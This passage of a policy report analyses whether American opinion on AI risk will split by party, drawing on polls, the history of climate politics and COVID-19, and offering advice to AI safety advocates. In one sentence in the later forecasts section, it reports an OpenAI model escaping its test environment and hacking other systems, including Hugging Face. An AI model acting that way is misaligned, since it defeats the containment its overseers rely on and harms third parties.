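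The parties already differed before the posts, though by less. An earlier YouGov survey found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would cause the end of the human race. The question wasn't limited to AI, and some people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Still, the result fits the polls on pace, where the parties had begun to separate before Trump used the word "hoax".

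### Agreement on control, disagreement on China

Most Republicans still wanted the government to guard against the dangers of AI, which suggests that most had not accepted that the danger was a hoax. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. The parties also agreed about protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about environmental harm, which mattered more to Democrats, and about competing with countries such as China, which mattered more to Republicans.

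*Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters that began the day after the posts, in which 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Fox News had found much the same in May on a similar question about protecting the public. The wording of both questions favours safety, and Trump's message had very little time to spread before the later poll began. But if Republicans had been ready to stop caring about safety once Trump dismissed it, one might have expected at least a few more of them to have done so.

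In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Another 18% disapproved, and 42% were unsure. A leader's supporters are more likely to follow him on a subject where they haven't made up their minds, so the unsure 42% are probably the most likely to follow Trump on AI.

Trump's older argument about China may be dividing voters by party more than the "hoax" posts are. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll published two days after the posts. In the poll, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow AI development and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead.

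A "real possibility" can be a small one, so the 63% figure is less alarming than it sounds. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 22% agreed that if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. Most Americans seem to believe that an AI catastrophe could happen but not to expect one.

A Republican could therefore become less inclined to say AI is moving too fast without deciding that the danger is imaginary. Perhaps they think the risk is real but that China would take it anyway. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico who worried about AI making people lazy but said "the speed doesn't really bother me". Such views could explain why the parties diverged on pace and on China while agreeing on control.

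The posts also didn't clearly give either party an advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better at handling it.

Opinion on data centres was already more partisan. Stan describes a New York Times/Siena poll, published the day after the first posts, in which 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building data centres to power AI. Trump's September campaign can't explain much of that 28-point gap, because Siena must have done most of its interviews before the campaign began. The Republican figure also counts against Trump's claim that Democrats had invented the opposition.

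### How COVID-19 divided the parties faster

Party differences over COVID-19 appeared within weeks. Trump had used the word "hoax" then too, calling Democrats' criticism of his response to the virus "their new hoax" at a rally on 28 February 2020. He later said he meant the criticism, not the disease, but many listeners could easily have missed the distinction.

Pew Research Center surveyed Americans between 10 and 16 March, less than three weeks later. It found that 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans saw the outbreak as a major threat to the health of the population, a gap of 26 points. By late March both figures had risen 19 points, to 78% and 52%, so the gap was unchanged. By July it had grown to 39 points, with Democrats at 85% and Republicans at 46%.

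*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) found a similar division in behaviour among 3,000 Americans surveyed on 20–23 March 2020. Republicans were less concerned than Democrats and less likely to report taking the precautions that health officials recommended. But they were more likely to support restricting trade and travel across borders. Party predicted people's answers more consistently than anything else the researchers measured.

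The partisan gap on AI in late September 2026 was nearly as wide as the one on COVID-19 in mid-March 2020, and each followed Trump's use of the word "hoax" by about two weeks. The similarity is partly coincidental, because the parties had been moving apart on AI since at least the summer, whereas no one had an opinion about COVID-19 before January 2020. The 26-point gap on COVID-19 therefore opened much faster than any gap in the AI polls.

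Cues were only one reason for that speed. Some of the worst early outbreaks were in Democratic cities such as Seattle and New York, so Democrats had more cause to worry at first. Governors were also closing schools and businesses by mid-March, so people had restrictions to resent almost as soon as they had heard of the virus. Nobody had yet asked Americans to give up anything comparable for AI safety.

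Trump's position soon became less clear on both AI and COVID-19. He signed the White House accord with AI executives fifteen days after the first posts. He had declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020, about two weeks after the rally, and by mid-April he was calling on people to "liberate" states from their restrictions. The partisan gap over COVID-19 kept growing into the summer, even though his supporters no longer had a simple line to follow. His mixed signals on AI may not slow the partisan split either.

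## Which conditions would sort AI risk by party as climate was sorted?

The climate record suggests six conditions that would help sort views on AI risk by party. In December 2026, AI met none of them fully and three partly. By the end of the 1990s, climate change had met three fully and two partly.

| Condition | Climate in the 1990s | AI in December 2026 | Sign that AI meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
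| Each party's leaders send one message | Partly met: Republicans began divided, but many questioned the science by 1997 | Partly met: Democrats are converging, Republicans are divided | A Republican loses a primary for supporting safety rules, or every serious contender for the 2028 nomination dismisses the risk |
| The industry's money settles on one party | Partly met: oil and gas companies gave Republicans 62% in 1990, and more later | Not met | AI companies and investors give Republicans over 70% in 2028, despite a Democratic Congress |
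| The main remedy suits one party or burdens the other's voters | Met from 1993, with the energy tax | Not met for safety tests, closer for a ban | A gap of 20 points on required testing, in a poll that names no politician |
| Advocates ally with one party | Met | Partly met | The main safety groups back only one party's candidates |
| A bill or treaty forces a party-line vote | Not met: no vote on a carbon dioxide limit divided the parties | Not met | At least 90% of each party votes on opposite sides of a bill on AI risk |
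| The issue fuses with an older divide | Met, through the environment and regulation | Partly met, through data centres | Views on the environment predict worry about losing control of AI |

The thresholds in the last column are judgements, and the conditions don't count equally. Cues from leaders are the best-supported explanation of how voters split on climate, so the first condition matters most directly. The others matter mainly because they push leaders toward opposing positions. They also reinforce one another, since a party that receives an industry's money has a reason to dislike remedies that would hurt that industry.

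In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff propose a similar list for AI. Their four "triggers" are competing definitions of the problem, the choice of remedy, the groups that get involved, and the existing policy area to which politicians attach the issue. They surveyed 129 state legislators' offices, about 2% of those they contacted, and studied AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. Because they studied only bills that passed, they could have missed partisan fights that killed others.

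### One message from each party's leaders

Between January and mid-October, mentions of technology by 21 possible Democratic candidates for president nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. Only jobs and the economy came up more often in the releases. These findings come from an analysis of nearly 30,000 X posts and 3,868 press releases, reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026).

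That isn't yet a single message on AI risk. The mentions clustered around data centres and banning phones in schools, and the analysis was for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to fracture, because the many different kinds of Democrat who won in November agree on little. Democrats can criticise AI companies together more easily than they can agree on the text of a law.

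Republicans are further from a single message. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws and failed to pass his own AI "bill of rights." The Trump administration told Republican legislators in Utah that it opposed their AI safety bill. Politico's *Poll* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the administration's AI plan, as saying that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

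Each party also has a member of Congress arguing for AI safety in the party's own terms. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the rules voters backed in the midterms. *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*, by the Republican Nathaniel Moran, appears in the same series of articles.

So voters have had mixed signals. The 2028 primaries will probably do more to determine whether AI risk becomes partisan than anything Trump posts before then. He can't run again, so Republicans will choose a new leader, and JD Vance and Ron DeSantis would give voters quite different cues on AI.

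### The industry's money

Businesses usually donate to whichever party holds power, but energy companies stayed with the Republicans after Democrats won Congress in 2006. If AI companies follow the usual pattern, their donations should shift towards the Democrats in 2027 and 2028. If they shift towards the Republicans instead, the industry has probably aligned itself with that party.

Leading the Future has so far supported both parties. According to Gage, it ended the election with more than $20 million unspent, and it says it is planning for 2028. Anthropic funds Public First, Leading the Future's main rival. The climate debate of the 1990s had no comparable industry split, because the big coal and oil companies mostly fought emissions limits together.

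Guardrails Alliance hopes Democratic candidates will refuse the AI industry's money. If candidates start refusing it, the industry will have only Republicans left to support, and Republicans will hear more from the industry.

Voters may already see AI companies as closer to one party. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

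### A remedy that suits one side

Taxes and limits on carbon threatened jobs in coal and oil states and raised energy prices for nearly everyone. Requiring a few AI companies to test their models would cost most voters nothing they would notice, and no Republican community depends on jobs that safety tests would eliminate.

Conservatives may still dislike the regulator. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly". They preferred particular measures, such as a kill switch or a duty to report incidents, to the idea of "more regulation". In the first round, people supported the measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, but this is the opposite of what solution aversion would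 predict, since people who like a remedy have no need to deny the problem to avoid it.

Agreement between the parties could fade as proposals become stricter. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that both parties can support a mild rule for different reasons, Republicans because it requires little of companies and Democrats because it could lead to something stronger. Early agreement may therefore overstate how much the parties have in common. In AIPI's June poll, a temporary ban divided voters more than safety reviews did, which is consistent with this. Most of the bills from December would let a regulator block a model, so Congress is already moving towards the more divisive proposals.

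### Advocates and their allies

Environmental groups had backed every Democratic presidential nominee for over a decade before the parties in Congress moved sharply apart. AI safety groups have not done that, and Public First works with both parties.

But only one of the prominent Republicans it backed, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, won in November, so it enters 2027 with more Democratic allies than Republican ones. Tomorrow Together spent against six Republicans, and one of its leaders, Rob Flaherty, is a former Harris campaign official.

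Some Democratic strategists treat AI as an issue to use against Republicans. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a survey by the pollster Blue Rose Research. ITIF writes that Blue Rose used the last slide to look for AI rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a technology think tank with its own views on regulation, but parties ordinarily look for messages that win support. Curi's *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (2026) reports that in late October Democrats bought $4 million of advertisements about AI in four House races.

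Voters may care more about whom the advocates appear to support than whom they actually support. David Sacks links AI safety to former Biden officials. If Republicans come to believe him, Public First's donations to Republican candidates may not change their minds.

### A vote that divides the parties

Climate opinion split by party without a party-line vote on carbon limits. The Senate voted 95 to 0 before Kyoto, and the gap among voters was already wide when the House narrowly passed a cap in 2009. Public argument over the Kyoto treaty, which was never submitted to the Senate, seems to have been enough to start the split. This suggests that a party-line vote can spread cues quickly but isn't necessary for sorting.

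The closest thing to a party-line vote on AI was the House's 2025 vote for a moratorium on state AI laws. But the moratorium was one provision in a huge bill that Democrats opposed anyway, so few voters could have learned much about AI from the vote.

A treaty would probably divide voters more than a domestic testing law, because the parties already disagree about coordinating AI rules with other countries. But Engagious found that some conservative men feared the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Kyoto lost Republicans by exempting China, and a treaty that clearly bound China might keep some of them.

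### Fusing with an older divide

Of the older partisan divides, AI is most likely to join the one over the environment. New York is the only state to have passed a moratorium on data centres, according to Mills and Curi. Hashim expects newly elected Democratic governors in Georgia and Texas to restrict building too, and cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American capacity. Once Democrats are stopping data centres and Trump is promoting them, Republicans who have no view on superintelligence could easily come to see worry about AI as an environmentalist cause.

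Concern about China could lead Republicans to oppose some limits on AI and support others. They care more than Democrats about winning the AI race, which is an argument against slowing down. But conservatives in the Engagious groups also worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, which is an argument for export controls and tighter security.

Jacobson and colleagues show that politicians have some choice about which policy area an issue is treated as part of. In Colorado, legislators from both parties backed limits on facial recognition once supporters presented the limits as a matter for schools as well as the police. In Idaho, supporters of a law on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend described it as a question of transparency, and avoided the partisan argument over criminal justice. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping", and it becomes harder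 as an issue grows more familiar. They think AI is already starting to be linked to policy areas associated with one party.

### Experiments with party labels

Researchers could measure how much party cues matter for AI by describing a safety law to survey respondents, telling a random half that Trump opposes it, and comparing the two groups' answers. No one appears to have published such a test for an AI policy in 2025 or 2026.

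It wouldn't be expensive. Suppose 60% of Republicans support the law without the label and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual 95% confidence level. Each version would need about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 376 Republicans

For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), the Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and randomly varied a congressional candidate's party and position on AI. Each person saw one combination and said whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates of their own party who would make companies liable for harming children.

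In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, voters on both sides turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption. In the states where he did worst, Republican voters favoured such candidates. If Republicans had simply been following a national cue, those in both sets of states should have answered more alike.

The study has weaknesses. It charts its effects without stating their sizes in the text, people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and the institute had already campaigned against preemption. It also tested whether a position on AI changes support for a candidate, while sorting concerns whether a candidate's party changes support for a position.

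The largest experiment used political messages without party labels. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues showed invented political statements about AI and automation to people in the United States, Germany and Italy, with a total sample of 11,418 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). A pessimistic statement about jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

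The statements brought people's views closer together. Both those who started out hopeful about the technology and those who started out pessimistic responded more to the statement that opposed their initial view. Non-pessimistic statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that AI may not follow the usual path from economic disruption to polarization, and that this could explain why politicians had said so little about AI.

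This is good evidence that arguments about AI alone don't divide people, but much weaker evidence about what happens when Trump makes the argument. The statements didn't come from a party, were more about jobs than loss of control, and reached people when neither party had much of a position on AI.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Telling people that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. If Republicans come to see an AI company as Democratic, they may similarly discount its warnings.

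In *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*, the progressive group Demand Progress reports that 70% of Democrats in its December 2025 poll wanted their leaders to oppose a ban on state AI laws, while 15% wanted them to support it. The poll told every Democrat that Trump was one of the ban's main backers, so it can't show how much his name affected their answers.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment, was planned to run between August and November 2026. Participants think about one of their identities, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 between organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The results could help show which older divide views on AI are most likely to follow.

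### Which party would be the worried one?

Before 2025, Republicans looked more likely than Democrats to become the party that favoured AI safety. Odd anon, a pseudonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that the right would favour safety unless something changed a great deal. The comment cites an Ipsos poll in which 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that uncontrollable effects of AI could risk the future of humankind. In a Monmouth poll, 31% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats were very worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race.

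There were reasons to expect this to last. Conservatives distrusted large technology companies, which they saw as liberal, and many worried about the technology's effects on children and religious life. When Toscano and Stone showed voters anonymous quotations about AI, the most popular was Pope Leo's request that AI's builders "cultivate moral discernment", with 60% agreeing. Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against the working man came second, with 44%, and Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation came last, with 32%.

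Republican worry about AI fell after Trump returned to office as the industry's champion. Democrats now seem more likely to become the worried party, because their leaders are more outspoken, their voters are more comfortable with regulation, and data centres connect AI to an issue already associated with their party. AI also threatens office work, and the graduates who do much of it lean Democratic.

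That order could reverse again if a Democrat wins in 2028, works closely with the AI companies and uses their systems across the government. Republicans would then distrust the president as well as Silicon Valley, which they have long viewed with suspicion. The party with more trust in the government's ability to regulate AI has already changed once, when the White House changed hands. Climate worry was never tested this way, because no Democratic president championed the fossil fuel industry as Trump has championed AI.

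### Why AI doesn't fit neatly on left and right

In the 1990s, voters could tell who was on which side of the climate debate by who stood to lose money. This is harder with AI, because some of the companies that a testing law would cover are asking for one, while investors and smaller companies object. A Republican can oppose such a law as a favour to big business, and a Democrat can distrust it for the same reason.

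Populists also blur the party divide on AI. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both want limits on it, and cautious members of both parties don't share their enthusiasm. Gage divides the people fighting over AI policy into six factions. Two of them, the left-wing populists and Trump's populist supporters, both oppose the technology investors on data centres, whereas a simple left-right split would put them on opposite sides.

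Other industries can also keep AI regulation from dividing along party lines. In Idaho, the cash bail business stood to gain from regulation of risk-prediction software, which threatened to replace it. Jacobson and colleagues argue that threatened industries helped make early AI laws bipartisan, though such industries adapt or disappear.

There is little sign abroad that support for AI regulation is inherently left-wing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI after controlling for other characteristics. People who thought AI was risky, or knew more about it, were more supportive. An average across seven countries could hide an ideological gap in one of them, so the finding is better evidence about the issue in general than about the United States.

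A Republican in 1989 could have given similar reasons about climate, but the parties still split. A complicated issue can take longer to sort by party, but voters don't need to understand the complications if their leaders simplify the issue.

### Forecasts of a split, and doubts

Researchers who expect views on AI to sort by party mostly point to what voters already believe. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers statistically grouped respondents by their pattern of answers and found four sets of beliefs about AI's economic effects. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to slow or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help to adapt. These beliefs lined up with existing political preferences,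 so the researchers think politicians could easily exploit them.

Jacobson and colleagues are less certain. They see the opportunities for cooperation narrowing as lobbying becomes better organised and the remedies become stronger. But they attribute the early agreement to choices by politicians and advocates, which implies that other choices could still extend it.

*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that Trump's order against state AI laws clarified where America's political factions stand. The order also went against most voters and much of his own party, so some of the division was among Republicans.

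Battiston and colleagues, however, doubt that AI will polarize voters as earlier economic shocks did, and Toscano and Stone call regulation "perhaps even politically unifying". Irwin and colleagues expect the main fight to be among Democrats. If they are right, Democratic leaders would send several messages, leaving their voters no single one to adopt.

Real harm from AI might also overwhelm party cues, though COVID-19 killed people in both parties and still divided them. In their first round, the Engagious researchers cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second, they described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. That persuaded people on both sides, and most of them had never heard of it. But no politician was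 telling the participants what to make of the story.

The case that AI risk will sort by party looks stronger, mainly because the doubters' best evidence predates the September posts. Their experiments were run when party leaders had said little about AI risk, so they don't show that voters would resist a clear message from their own side, and voters didn't resist such messages on climate.

### Illustration: a testing bill reaches the floor in 2027

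In this hypothetical, a bill reaches the floor of both chambers in spring 2027. It would make companies submit their most advanced models to independent tests and let a federal regulator block the dangerous ones. Democrats control Congress, but Trump keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). The two versions below are illustrations with invented numbers, not forecasts.

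In the first version, a Democrat and a Republican sponsor the bill together in each chamber. It passes with dozens of Republican votes, and Trump signs it, calling it a stronger form of his own accord with the companies. The bill gets little coverage because there is little conflict to report. If a Republican voter in Ohio hears about it at all, she hears that her senator voted for it and the president approved.

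In the second case, no Republican sponsors the bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so suppose four Republicans join 56 Democrats in voting for it. Almost every House Republican votes no. Trump vetoes the bill, calling it a Democratic attack on American industry, and Congress fails to override him. The fight lasts for weeks. Republicans who voted no have to defend their votes, so they repeat the arguments against the bill to their constituents, and Democrats put the veto in their 2028 advertisements.

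AIPI's question about a formal review like the one for new drugs gives a starting point, with 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans in favour. In the first version, suppose a quarter of voters hear about the signing. One in ten of the Republicans among them who weren't in favour come round, and one in ten of the Democrats who were in favour cool on a policy that now has Trump's name on it. In the second, suppose half of all voters hear about the veto. A quarter of the Republican supporters among them drop the policy, and a quarter of the Democrats who had held back adopt it:

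Republicans after the veto: 64 − (0.5 × 0.25 × 64) = 56%

Democrats after the veto: 76 + (0.5 × 0.25 × 24) = 79%

| Support for the review | Before | Joint bill, signed | Party-line vote, then a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 76% | 74% | 79% |
| Republicans | 64% | 65% | 56% |
| Gap in points | 12 | 9 | 23 |

If only one in ten changed their minds after the veto, the gap would rise to about 16 points instead of 23. The prediction that the gap would grow is more reliable than the estimate of its size, because more people hear about a fight than about an agreement, and those who hear about a fight learn which side to take.

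In a third version, which may be the most likely to mislead advocates, the bill has Republican sponsors but Trump vetoes it. Republican voters then get conflicting cues from their own side, and the president's is probably stronger. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarises an experiment for Politico in which the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in tax for a bill he endorsed. On some measures, his backing had more than twice the effect of backing from other Republican lawmakers. His opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist him, which suggests that a veto would also push Democrats towards the bill.

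The experiment was about taxes, and Tappin and Mckay (2026) point out in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that the strength of a cue varies a great deal with the subject. According to the NOMIS Foundation's description of their results, *Policy over party* (2026), people with clear information about a policy relied less on their party's position, while encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. A voter who knows that the bill means safety tests for a few very large companies would be less swayed by party than one who knows only that Trump vetoed it.

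## Would a party split make AI policy harder to pass, and can advocates prevent one?

The climate record suggests that a party split makes laws rarer and easier to undo, though a united party can still pass a big one. A split could hurt AI safety rules more than it has hurt climate policy, because Congress would struggle to pass them by the route Democrats used for their 2022 climate law. Advocates have some influence over whether a split happens, but probably less than the advice they receive implies.

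### What partisanship cost environmentalists

Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that environmentalists gained nothing from the partisan split. He writes that it did not make their cause more popular, but made laws harder to pass and caused executive policy to fluctuate.

In 1990, according to the polls he cites, over 70% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next 20 years, overall support declined because Republican support fell sharply while Democratic support hardly changed. Answers to Gallup's questions on global warming stayed roughly flat from 2001 to 2021, although scientists became more certain. The Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion (2025) has since found that a record 77% of Americans say there is solid evidence of warming. But its series began only in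 2008, and Pew had also found 77% before its figure dropped to 59% in 2010, so the record may just be a return to an earlier level.

Heninger also counted major environmental laws and amendments in each presidential term since 1945. Congress passed most of them between the 1960s and the 1980s, and far fewer after the parties divided. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway, because the parties were moving apart on most issues. The count covers subjects such as pollution, waste and endangered species, so it could easily miss a climate law consisting of tax credits.

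Treaties follow a similar pattern. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but has not approved four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. The Kyoto Protocol, one of those four, is a poor example of partisan obstruction because senators of both parties had opposed that kind of treaty in advance.

Presidential reversals are the most convincing part of Heninger's case because they followed elections so closely. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. The Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) also reports that Trump's first administration rolled back more than 100 environmental rules.

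### What one party can pass alone

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is the best evidence that a committed party can pass major climate policy without the other party's votes. It passed the House by 220 to 207, in what the Associated Press (2022) called a party-line vote, and the Senate by 51 to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. According to *Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act and One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026), studies projected that it would roughly double the emissions cuts the country would otherwise have made by 2035.

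Sorting by party probably helped the Inflation Reduction Act pass. In 2009, 44 House Democrats voted against a cap on carbon dioxide, and the bill needed Republican votes to pass the House. By 2022, Democrats were united enough to pass a climate law without Republican votes, even though one of their 50 senators represented West Virginia, a coal state.

Democrats had to pass the Inflation Reduction Act through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures without the usual 60 votes. Michigan Public (2022) explains that this restricted the act to measures that directly change federal spending or revenue, so Democrats could pay companies to build clean power stations but could not have capped emissions.

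That restriction matters more for AI. Congress could use reconciliation to fund government testing, but creating a regulator with the power to block a dangerous model is not a budget measure. Republicans did try to fit their moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill by tying it to federal money, so advocates might find a similar workaround. Otherwise a Democratic bill needs Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate or to override a veto by Trump.

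Advocates could also turn to state governments. *States must lead the way on climate*, from the Center for American Progress, reported that 24 governors belonged to a coalition committed to continuing climate action as Trump returned to office. Renae Marshall and Matthew Burgess found that a third of the state climate bills they examined passed with sponsors from both parties, according to UC Santa Barbara. A few states could regulate much of the AI industry, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. But a Republican Congress that saw AI safety as a Democratic cause would have more reason to try again to preempt state AI laws.

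A party that owns an issue can also stop talking about it. *Trump has created climate opportunity* (The American Prospect, 2026) reports that Biden apparently got no credit from voters for the act, and that the Searchlight Institute, a centrist think tank, advised Democrats, "don't say climate change". *What Comes First for Climate in the New Congress?* (Ellison, 2026) notes that many candidates in close races in 2026 did play the subject down. Democrats then won both chambers, but *Democrats plan to push clean energy to lower bills* (McDermott, 2026) reports that climate was not necessarily near the top of their list. If only one party backed AI safety, the issue would likewise depend on that party's other priorities.

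### What the 2025 repeal left standing

When the act passed, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was confident that it would endure (Fortune, 2022). Less than three years later, Republicans cut it back, also through reconciliation.

Congress repealed only part of the Inflation Reduction Act. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) explains that new wind and solar projects had to begin construction by early July 2026 or start producing electricity before 2028 to qualify for the main credits. Other zero-emission plants, such as nuclear ones, can get full credits if construction begins before 2033. Spending on the credit for making clean-energy parts will fall by about half, while one credit for capturing carbon became more generous. Bermel's *Glass Half Full* (2026) adds that Congress rescinded most of the act's grant and loan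 programmes.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Roosevelt Institute compares three models of how far American emissions will fall below their 2005 level by 2035:

| Model | Under Biden-era policies | After the 2025 law | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton ZERO Lab | 40–44% | 25% | 15–19 |
| Rhodium Group | 41% | 32% | 9 |
| Energy Innovation | 45% | 41% | 4 |

Bermel is among the optimists. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *New analysis shows that after the OBBBA most of the power sector's clean transition still stands*, she estimates that 67% of the cuts in power-sector emissions expected between 2025 and 2035 will survive. She used Energy Innovation's model, which shows the smallest loss of the three. Her estimate leaves out the administration's permitting freezes and stop-work orders, but she expects growing electricity demand to more than make up for them.

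The repeal supports Heninger's view that one-party laws are fragile. Companies cancelled $57 billion of planned clean-energy investment in 2025, compared with $11 billion in 2023. Early Republican proposals would have ended all the credits. But Republicans in Congress, none of whom had voted for the law, rallied to keep many of them, presumably because businesses in their states were benefiting.

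An AI testing law would gain fewer defenders than the clean energy tax credits did, because it would build no factories and its main benefit would be disasters that never happened, which voters can't see. A company could also stop testing its models as soon as the law lapsed, whereas a solar farm keeps running after Congress repeals the credit that paid for it. So durable support from both parties probably matters more for AI safety than it did for clean energy.

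### Building ties in both parties

Heninger's most important advice is to find allies in both parties early, including congressional staff and think-tank analysts. He contrasts this with the climate movement's reliance on Al Gore. He notes that as late as 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism, so the others may still have been open to persuasion.

*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* objects that Heninger seems to assume environmentalists could have produced a Republican counterpart to Al Gore. Even a Republican ally might not have been enough, since Newt Gingrich cosponsored a climate bill but later led an attack on environmental regulation as House speaker.

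In *Seeds of Dissensus*, Cannon (2026) describes that attack from inside the EPA, where he became general counsel in 1995. The House's 1995 spending bill would have cut the agency's budget by 30% and added at least 16 restrictions on its work. Many of the laws at stake had passed with broad support from both parties, but that had not protected them. Carol Browner, the head of the EPA, campaigned publicly against what she called a "rollback", and in the end the agency's budget rose by 2%. Cannon was on one side of this fight, but the budget figures support his account.

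House Republicans chose to start that fight, and better diplomacy by environmentalists might not have stopped them. Still, their plans stalled in the Senate, which Republicans also controlled. Allies in both parties may do more to limit the damage from a split than to prevent one.

AI safety advocates already have some Republicans to work with, since Josh Hawley and several others want limits on AI. It may be harder to follow Heninger's next piece of advice, which is not to give up on a party once a split has begun. Public First might be tempted to concentrate on Democrats, since most of the prominent Republicans it backed lost in November. But a split can grow much wider after it begins. On climate, the average gap between the parties on Gallup's four questions was only 16 points in 2001, and it is now 60.

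### Keeping the cause separate

Heninger also warns against "mission creep", in which a movement takes on its allies' other goals. Environmental organisations now promote liberal positions on many subjects and reliably endorse Democrats. He points out that more people agree with them about the environment alone than about all of the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

Unlike Gingrich's decisions, this was largely up to the advocates, but it may have been a result of the split rather than a cause. According to the review, Heninger concedes in the full report that it is unclear how closely environmental groups were associated with social justice when the parties began to divide. The groups' endorsements of Democrats came earlier, but so did Republican provocation. By the time the Sierra Club endorsed Ronald Reagan's opponent in 1984, Reagan's first appointees had already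 tried to weaken environmental rules.

AI safety groups lose little by staying out of unrelated arguments, so this is sensible advice even if it would not have kept environmentalism from becoming partisan. They lose more by staying neutral in elections, because they give up the chance to reward politicians who help.

### Getting the first bill right

Heninger cites the 1993 energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol as flawed proposals that gave opponents something to rally against. Advocates and their allies had real choices in both cases. Clinton could have proposed a simpler tax, and he knew the Senate's view before his government signed the treaty. The review suggests that both may have been reasonable gambles that failed. Lobbyists also demanded many of the exemptions that made the tax look bad, so its supporters were not entirely to blame for its design.

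The Inflation Reduction Act offered subsidies instead of a tax, and still no Republican voted for it, which suggests that good policy design may not be enough to win votes from both parties. But the design did help much of the act survive, so it can matter even after a split.

An AI bill can be badly designed simply because it is out of date. Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have become unworkable within a few years. A fixed technical threshold in a first law would therefore be risky. Letting a regulator update the threshold would help, but would also give more power to an agency that conservatives may distrust.

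### Separating facts from values

Advocates who present a policy as if it followed directly from the science may persuade people at first. Heninger thinks this backfires later, because people who reject the policy become more dismissive of the science. This effect resembles solution aversion, and the evidence that it is large is similarly uncertain.

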